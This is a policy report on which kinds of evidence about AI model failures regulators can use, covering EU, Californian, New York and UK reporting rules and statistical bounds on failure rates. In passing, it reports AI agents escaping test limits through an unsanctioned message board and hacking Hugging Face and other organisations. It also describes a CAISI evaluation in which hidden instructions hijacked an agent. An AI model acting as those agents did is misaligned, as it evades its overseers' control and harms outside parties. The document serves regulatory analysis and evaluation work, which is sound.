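# What Form of Evidence About AI Model Failures Regulators Can Use

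## What regulators decide and what failure evidence they receive

Developers of AI models, outside auditors and academic researchers regularly find models doing things they should not, such as helping with a cyberattack, leaking private data or giving harmful medical advice. A failure here means an output or action that breaks a stated safety, legal or performance requirement. Governments have begun to oversee the companies that build these models, and regulators usually learn of failures from someone else's written account. These accounts take several forms, and the form largely determines what a regulator can do next.

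In a hypothetical case, users ask a company's chatbot whether they can take two medicines together, and it sometimes approves a combination that can cause fatal bleeding. The company knows this and could report it in any of four ways.

The company could report that its chatbot gave dangerous answers to 3 of 1,000 test questions, a rate of 0.3%. If users ask 100,000 such questions a day, and the test questions resemble theirs, an official will probably estimate 300 dangerous answers a day and start considering an order. The company could instead hand over ten transcripts. The official can then show a pharmacist exactly what the chatbot wrote, and the pharmacist can confirm that it might kill someone, which is reason enough to open a file. But the official can't calculate a rate without knowing how many answers the ten came from.

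Suppose the company writes instead that "200 expert hours of searching found it". This is weak evidence that ordinary users will rarely encounter the failure, since the experts may have found it in their second hour. The official may still assume that it took specialists five working weeks to find, and give the file low priority. If the company writes "we tested 40 of 50 identified uses", the official will naturally ask about the other ten. If those include children's doses, the official will want more testing before forming any view. The statement also doesn't include how the chatbot did on the forty uses that were tested.

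Regulators can receive four kinds of evidence about the same chatbot's failures, and none substitutes for another. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials in which they could have occurred. An example catalogue is a collection of individual failures with their inputs, outputs and context. A search-effort disclosure states the people, time, computing, access and methods used to look for failures. A coverage claim states which situations, uses or hazards the tests reached. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on testing safety-critical software, argues that examples can't replace rates because a single counterexample proves that a program can fail, but a certifying authority also needs to know how often the triggering conditions occur in service.

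### What each decision has to establish

An official may have to prove up to six things about the chatbot, though hardly any decision requires all six: that it gave the dangerous answer (existence), how often it does so (frequency), how badly the answer could hurt someone (severity), what in the model or the product around it produces the answer (cause), what the company knew and when (knowledge), and that a particular patient fell ill because of the answer (causation of harm).

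| Decision | What the official must establish | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | A credible sign that the failure exists | Frequency, cause, harm |
| Demanding documents | That the documents bear on a legal duty | Whether any failure occurred |
| Ordering a correction | Existence, severity, and enough about cause to say what must change | Exact frequency, knowledge |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model | Severity and scale, and that a milder order would not do | Knowledge, harm already done |
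| Penalising a false claim | What the company claimed and that it was false or unsupported; under some laws, also knowledge or carelessness | Often frequency and harm |
| Comparing models | Frequency, measured the same way for each model | Cause, knowledge |
| Writing a rule | A severe or recurring problem, and a cause that the rule would reach | Any one company's fault |

Causation of harm matters mainly when an agency seeks money for victims. It is usually the hardest of the six to prove, because the patient's doctor, a pharmacy leaflet and many other factors besides the chatbot's answer may have affected whether the patient ended up in hospital.

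When a regulator penalises a false claim, it judges what the company said about its model, so the evidence it needs depends on the claim. If the company advertised that its chatbot never approves a dangerous combination, one authentic transcript of the chatbot doing so contradicts the advertisement, and the error rate hardly matters. But if the company advertised fewer than one error in a thousand answers, the case depends entirely on the actual error rate.

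Numbers must meet a higher standard for comparing models than for any other decision, because small choices in scoring can reverse a ranking. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's published safety documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the view that the model could have helped. That choice is cautious and defensible, but a rival that scored refusals as inability would report a less capable model for identical behaviour.

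Rule-making differs from the other decisions because it doesn't involve accusing anyone. A legislature can therefore act on a well-founded forecast, which wouldn't be enough for a prosecutor to fine a company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that evidence for policy should include predictions, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harms.

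Who bears the burden of proof also matters. Medicines regulators generally require the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe before it goes on sale, so missing evidence keeps the drug off the market. The EU's AI Act requires no such approval for general-purpose models, so when evidence is missing, the model will tend to stay on the market until the regulator makes a case against it. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems from partial information, argues that enforcement of AI rules often falters for this reason, and attributes the problem to weak requirements for transparency and model access.

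*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors justify the evidence they require for a decision in light of the claim in question, the severity and distribution of the errors, whether the consequences can be reversed, and what alternatives exist. Where the evidence has several credible readings, the assessor should ask whether the same action is justified under each of them. This seems the most practical rule on offer. If the evidence on the chatbot is compatible with anything from one dangerous answer in 10,000 to one in 200, blocking answers about that one drug combination makes sense across the whole range, so the official can order the block now and continue measuring. Withdrawing the chatbot perhaps makes sense only near the top of the range.

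### Regulators and testing bodies

Some of the government bodies that receive failure evidence can compel a company to act, and others can only ask. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, can compel action and can demand documents and testimony. To show deception, it must prove that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choice, but not that the company intended to mislead them. To show unfairness, it must prove that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Severity and frequency therefore matter far more in an unfairness case than in a deception case. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, many of which set penalties per violation, so the number of violations can matter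 more than the rate.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models and study their risks. They cannot fine a developer or take a model off the market, and they depend on developers' cooperation for early access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. But these bodies do not have to meet a burden of proof, so they can publish a finding with wide error bars, or one about a model even when no law has been broken. A regulator can then use the finding to justify its own inquiry.

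### The AI Office's powers

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers: asking for documents, testing the model and requesting measures. The proof these powers require also increases, though unevenly.

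Article 91 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", even if nobody has seen a failure. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. This is the Act's category for the most advanced models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale.

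More requests followed in October, to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents being tested at both companies had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal proceedings may open in December or January, but that by 6 December the Commission had gone no further than these requests.

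Under Article 92 the Office may test a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A provider that answers a request with only ten transcripts can therefore give the Office grounds to test its model. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. In principle, the Office can therefore measure a model's failure rate itself instead of accepting the company's figure. But its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according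 to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so the Office will presumably rely on developers' accounts for most models most of the time.

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure. It can ask a provider to meet its basic duties, such as documentation. It can ask for steps to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The invented chatbot would probably meet that test only if the official could show how often it failed and how much it was used; ten transcripts would not be enough. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Oddly, the article sets no condition for this measure, the gravest of the three, beyond "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality presumably requires more proof for a recall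 than for a paperwork correction, but how much more remains open. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, raised the possibility of recall on 11 September but said it was for "extreme cases".

The Commission can act on less proof in two ways. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph likens this to settlements in EU competition law that involve no finding of infringement. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding" of infringement, meaning one that looks right at first sight.

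Fines require the most evidence. Under Article 101, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. Grounds for a fine include incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an Article 91 request. A company that had measured the 0.3%, received a request for its test results, and replied only with the 200 hours could therefore be fined even if its chatbot had never hurt anyone.

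### Four statistical terms

A denominator is the number of trials or uses against which failures are counted. Three dangerous answers in 1,000 questions make a rate of 0.3%, and three in 100,000 make 0.003%. Without a denominator, there is no rate. The rate also depends on the trial unit, meaning what counts as one trial. If the 1,000 questions came from 100 conversations and all three dangerous answers fell in one of them, a company can truthfully report failures in 0.3% of answers or in 1% of conversations. Collections of incidents often have no denominator. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) brings together 487 public disclosures about AI agents but rules out estimating failure rates from them, because public disclosures do not show how many agents ran without incident.

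A null result is a test or search that found no failure. Suppose the company asks its chatbot 520 questions and gets no dangerous answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model failing once in every 1,000 trials would show no failures in 520 trials 59.4% of the time. The company would therefore be more likely than not to get a null result, even if its chatbot would give 100 dangerous answers a day to the users imagined above.

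The upper confidence bound is more useful than a bare report of no failures because it gives the highest failure rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with what the testers observed. For zero failures in 520 trials, the 95% bound is 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5 in 100 such tests would find no failures. An official can treat rates above 0.57% as ruled out at that confidence, provided the trials were independent and resembled real use. At 100,000 questions a day, there could still be up to 570 dangerous answers daily.

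A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a result is if the model is unsafe than if it is acceptable. Suppose officials would accept one failure in 100,000 questions and would call one in 1,000 unsafe. The unsafe model has a 59.4% chance of answering 520 questions without a failure, and the acceptable one has a 99.5% chance, so the ratio for a clean run is about 0.6. An official who initially thought the two equally likely should lower the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 37%. The chances of at least one failure in the same run are 40.6% and 0.5%, a ratio of about 78, which should leave the same official nearly certain that the model is unsafe.

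The figure of 78 holds only because the testers fixed the number of questions in advance. If they had kept asking questions until they found a failure, even the acceptable chatbot would have failed eventually, so the failure alone would have a ratio of 1. The official would then need to know how many questions they had asked.

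## What laws and codes require developers to report

Whether officials learn how many questions the testers asked depends on where the company offers its chatbot and how powerful the underlying model is. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models can sign a code of practice that commits them to handing over detailed test evidence. California has required much shorter reports since January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The UK has no such law.

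These rules apply to whoever trained the model, so a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model usually doesn't have to file any of the reports. From here on, we assume that the company in the drug-advice example trained its own model and that the model is large enough for all the rules to apply.

### The EU code's Model Report

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed requirements. The code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can use it to show the AI Office that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, although following the code is not conclusive proof. Those that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance some other way.

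Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model and give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin the developer has allowed. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't help a novice carry out a cyberattack because it loses track of long tasks, but that this argument would fail if users could connect the model to a certain kind of planning software. If such software appears, the developer must update the report. The requirement to name these conditions is perhaps the most useful in the code, because it gives officials something definite to check after release.

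The developer also decides what "acceptable" means. Under Measure 4.1 it sets its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. It can estimate a risk as a probability or just a word, and "moderate" is one of the code's examples. Two developers could both report a moderate risk of cyberattack and have very different probabilities in mind.

Measure 7.3 covers the evidence behind the argument. The developer must supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe the tests and tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. Where applicable, it must compare the scores with human performance and across model versions and test settings. Such a report should let an official see choices like OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes. But the code sets no common scoring method,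 so the official still couldn't rank two models whose developers had scored them differently.

The code also does not specifically require a failure rate. Samwald and colleagues list large enough samples and tests of statistical significance only as examples of how a developer may show that its evaluations are accurate. A developer could therefore report that it found no failures and leave out the upper confidence bound on the failure rate. An official could calculate that bound from the number of trials, which a proper description of the test should include.

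The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough for an official to see what the questions looked like and whether the scoring seems sensible, but far too few to estimate a rate. The developer must include any trajectory (the record of what a model did during a task) that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and initially decides which trajectories qualify. The AI Office can then ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples, which it could use to rescore part of a test itself.

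On search effort, the report must describe the access and resources that the developer gave its own testers and any outside ones. An appendix sets the standard for their work. Testers should draw out at least as much from the model as the people likely to misuse it could, and should have, as appropriate, a version with the fewest safety measures. They should also have enough time, and the appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The "200 expert hours" in the earlier example could mean one person working for 25 business days, which would reach that figure, or five people working for five, which would not.

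A Model Report would probably not cover the drug-advice failure. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also follows a structured process to identify other systemic risks, and describes that process in the report. The process covers public health, but the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model could also approve a fatal combination of medicines. The company could therefore fairly argue for leaving the failure out, and the AI Office might never receive the 0.3% figure through a Model Report.

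Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model. Signatories are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. They must attach any reports the evaluators produced, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or explain why there were none.

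### Who can read a Model Report, and when

Under Measure 7.7, developers give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. They cannot withhold information from the Office because it is a trade secret. This makes the report more useful to the Office than published documents, from which developers can remove a lot.

The rules on timing are weaker. If the Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it must provide an interim report with its justification and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique, but this report need not include the test results. For about three weeks, the Office may therefore have the developer's argument without the evidence for it. At 100,000 questions a day, users could ask the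 chatbot about two million questions in that time.

Developers must update the report when something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new way of using the model. If a developer's own change to the model triggers an update, the developer must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For each of its most capable models, it must send a new version of the report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and tendencies have stayed the same, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it counts as at least as safe as a model already assessed.

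Signatories must also keep records that the Office sees only if it asks, including detailed descriptions of the evaluations and the key decisions in the risk assessment. They could help the Commission prove negligence by showing what a company knew and when.

Signatories only have to publish a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information, and they need only describe the results and safety measures at a high level. An outside researcher therefore can't tell from the summary whether the full report contains the five samples, or whether they were chosen at random.

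### What California and New York make developers publish

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The law firm Davis Polk explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Older summaries of the Act can mislead because the amendments changed its scope and penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, for instance, that the definition of a large developer now depends on revenue instead of computing power.

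Both laws now use the same thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions, none of which is evidence of failure.

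Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their own safety framework. The framework is a public document that describes, among other things, how the developer sets risk thresholds and responds to incidents. California requires the same summaries. Neither law specifies what a summary must contain. A developer that wrote "we assessed the model for cyber risk and found it below our threshold" would seem to have summarised both the assessment and its result, without providing any figures or transcripts or saying how long it tested the model.

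The California and New York laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They also require large developers to follow their own frameworks. In New York, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

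This arrangement probably discourages detail, because a published failure rate of 0.01% is much easier to prove wrong than a rate described as "low". New York's penalty clause also names only large developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must still publish its report and disclose incidents, but the clause sets no penalty if it doesn't.

Both laws limit catastrophic risk to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The chatbot's drug advice would fall outside this definition even if it killed hundreds of people in separate incidents.

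Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's Act doesn't require them to send that version to the state. However, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can add more detailed reporting rules without another vote in the legislature.

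In both states, large developers must also send officials a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries matter because a model can do harm before its release, as when agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations.

### Incident reports

Signatories of the EU code must report serious incidents involving their models to the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues list nine items under Measure 9.2:

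1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the material available that shows the model's involvement
6. what the developer has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed
9. any connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

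The first report contains items one to seven, and Measure 9.3 sets its deadline by the type of harm. Developers have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights. They must report even if they only reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

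An official with a full set of these reports would learn a lot about severity and cause, but usually not about frequency, because only the ninth item covers more than the single incident. Each deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so it would never start for a developer that never looked. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

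The two American states require far less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, singles out New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York officials should therefore hear about incidents early, but they may learn little from the reports, since the Act requires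 no analysis of the cause and lets developers decide whether to amend their first report.

The states also count fewer events. A critical safety incident must be one of four things:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour

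If a patient died after following the chatbot's advice, a signatory of the EU code would have ten days to report the death, but would not have to report it to California or New York.

The hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a harder case. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the UK's AI minister from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes the incident. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face. Under the EU code, this looks like a cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline. Under the state definition, if nobody was hurt and the damage was under $1 billion, it could count only as deception of the developer. It is arguable whether OpenAI owed California a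 report, because lawyers could dispute whether using the message board deceived OpenAI, what the test was designed to bring out, and whether the episode showed a greater catastrophic risk.

Both laws exempt individual filings from freedom-of-information requests, so the public has no right to read them. New York's office may pass reports to other agencies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Members of the public can also file reports in New York, but the office is required to review only those from developers. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's equivalent begins in 2027. These annual reports may contain only a handful of incidents, because few companies qualify as large frontier developers, and may not show how much people used the models.

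### Drafts in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

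Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. According to Roll Call, a safety group also objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But the audits would have produced regular evidence from someone other than the developer, which neither state law requires.

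Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft, which would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. An agency with the power to block a model would need good evidence of severity and scale, which the summaries that developers now publish under state law would hardly provide. A duty of care would probably make search effort matter more, since reasonable care depends partly on how hard a company looked for problems.

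The state laws stand unless Congress passes a bill that overrides them. New York's law already provides for a federal system that leaves it in place. The state's office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as New York's. Developers can then comply with the state law by following the federal rule and sending the state copies of their reports.

### The missing requirements in the UK

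In the letter, dated 4 September 2026, Onwurah also asked the minister, Kanishka Narayan, what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face hack and whether they were adequate. Three days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described several cases that summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had reported such incidents.

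*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps. These include the lack of "safety-proof evidence before release", mandatory incident reporting, legal powers to gain access to models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt deployment.

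The committee praised the AI Security Institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety.

The committee also argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The same criticism applies to the EU code and both state laws, which let developers define the thresholds against which they judge their own models. A regulator could receive every test result and still have no official standard for deciding whether the results are good enough.

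Earlier, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee had proposed asking the companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control may be failing. Such a rule would cover many events in which nobody was hurt, including the Hugging Face hack. The committee has since begun a longer inquiry. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it will compare the protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the evidence it hears, including on how companies test models and report incidents.

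### The requirements compared

California and New York share a column because their reporting requirements are nearly identical apart from deadlines. The UK has no column because it has no equivalent requirements.

| | EU code (signatories) | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | All relevant test results, with how the developer ran and scored the tests; no minimum sample or confidence bound | A summary of results, with no figures required |
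| Examples | Five or more random samples per relevant evaluation, important trajectories, and more samples on request | None |
| Search effort | Elicitation methods; access and resources for testers | Only the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Coverage | Four compulsory risks, how the developer identified others, and its assumptions about use | A summary of the catastrophic risk assessments |
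| Incidents | Nine items; first report within 2 to 15 days | Four items; 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| Reasoned argument | Why the risks are acceptable, and when that reasoning would fail | None for each model |
| Who sees it | AI Office: the full report, apart from national security redactions. Public: at most a summary | Public: the framework and transparency report, with redactions. State officials: incident reports and internal-use summaries |
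| Left to the developer | What counts as acceptable, most of the test design, which trajectories matter | Risk thresholds, test design, how much detail to give |

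## Failure rates measured in tests

Even under the EU code, the AI Office can receive a failure rate without a confidence bound. An official who reads that the drug-advice chatbot failed on 3 of 1,000 questions then has to work out how strong the evidence is. That takes some arithmetic, but it also depends on how the testers counted.

### How testers build a rate

To measure a failure rate, testers must decide what counts as one trial, what counts as a failure, and which questions to ask. A different choice on any of these can change the rate substantially, even when the model stays the same.

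*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much a failure rate can depend on whether a trial is one attempt or several. It describes tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The testers hid malicious instructions in emails and files that the agent had to read, and checked whether it followed them. Across five malicious tasks, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose to 80%. Both figures are correct, but an official worried about attackers who can try as often as they like should use the second.

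The choice of attack mattered even more. The strongest attack in the existing test suite hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so they hadn't just fitted the attacks to the test.

An average can also hide how often the most serious failures occur. The 57% is an average over five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The ransom attack had a low success rate, and it counts as much toward the average as the harmless email. An official who has to establish severity would learn much more from the five separate rates.

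The scoring method is probably the hardest choice to check from outside. If the chatbot approves a fatal combination of medicines but adds "ask your pharmacist first", testers would disagree about whether to count that as a failure. Testers also often use a second AI model to score the answers, because people can't read thousands of them quickly, and that model makes mistakes too.

When failures are rare, a few false alarms can outnumber them. If 0.3% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, the measured rate will be about 1.3%, more than four times the true rate. If the judge instead misses half the dangerous answers and raises no false alarms, the measured rate will be half the true rate. The official therefore needs the judge's error rates, or enough of the chatbot's answers to rescore part of the test by hand.

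### What a test with no failures rules out

The arithmetic is simplest when a test finds nothing. If the chatbot fails at a rate p, it has a chance of 1 − p of answering one question safely, and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of answering n independent questions safely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits it to a 1983 article for doctors by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

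This gives the earlier bound of 0.57% for 520 clean questions. With 2,100, the size of the largest test set the paper reviews, the bound falls to 0.14%, or one in 701. At 100,000 questions a day, that still allows up to about 140 dangerous answers.

These are one-sided bounds, which give only an upper limit on the rate. Some testers report two-sided intervals instead, which raises the upper end to 0.71% for the same 520 questions without a failure. An official who compares bounds from two developers should check that both used the same convention.

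Tests that find failures also give only a range for the true failure rate. For 3 failures in 1,000 questions, the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. The official who estimated 300 dangerous answers a day could therefore be facing anywhere from about 60 to 870. That range is too wide to support a claim that this chatbot is safer than a rival with 5 failures in 1,000.

The same formula shows how often an unsafe model would pass a test by luck. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this false certification, and the table uses the paper's figures. The last column comes from a stricter standard, which the next part explains.

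| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 questions | Chance of no failures in 2,100 questions | Questions needed to keep that chance below 5% | Clean questions needed if an unsafe release costs 100 times a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

A 520-question test is therefore quite good at detecting a chatbot that fails once in 100 questions, but nearly useless for detecting one that fails once in 10,000. The value of a clean result depends on the failure rate the official is worried about.

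Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

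Chatbots accumulate trials much faster. The one in our example answers three million questions a month, enough to bring the bound down to one in a million if someone could score every answer reliably. But ordinary traffic provides little evidence about failures that only a rare kind of user would trigger, such as someone trying to build a weapon.

### From the cost of a mistake to a sample size

Someone still has to decide how many trials without a failure are enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives a number from how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and how likely the model seemed to be unsafe before the test. A regulator can state both judgments in advance.

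Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. Release then makes sense only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. A regulator that starts from even odds therefore needs a clean test result with a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower, which means an acceptable model is at least 100 times as likely to produce that result as an unsafe one.

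The calculation also needs a failure rate for the acceptable model. The paper sets it at half the unsafe rate, because halving is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. Each clean question multiplies the odds by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), where p is the unsafe rate. When p is 1 in 100, this factor is about 0.995, and it takes 915 clean questions in a row to bring the odds down to 1 to 100. It takes 9,204 when p is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 when p is 1 in 10,000.

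The number depends much more on the failure rate than on how harmful an unsafe release would be. If the regulator thought an unsafe release 1,000 times as harmful as a delay, the number would rise only from 9,204 to about 13,800. If it started with a 10% suspicion that the model was unsafe, instead of 50%, the number would fall to about 4,800. Officials can therefore use this method without agreeing on exactly how harmful a disaster would be, but they must agree on which failure rate is unacceptable.

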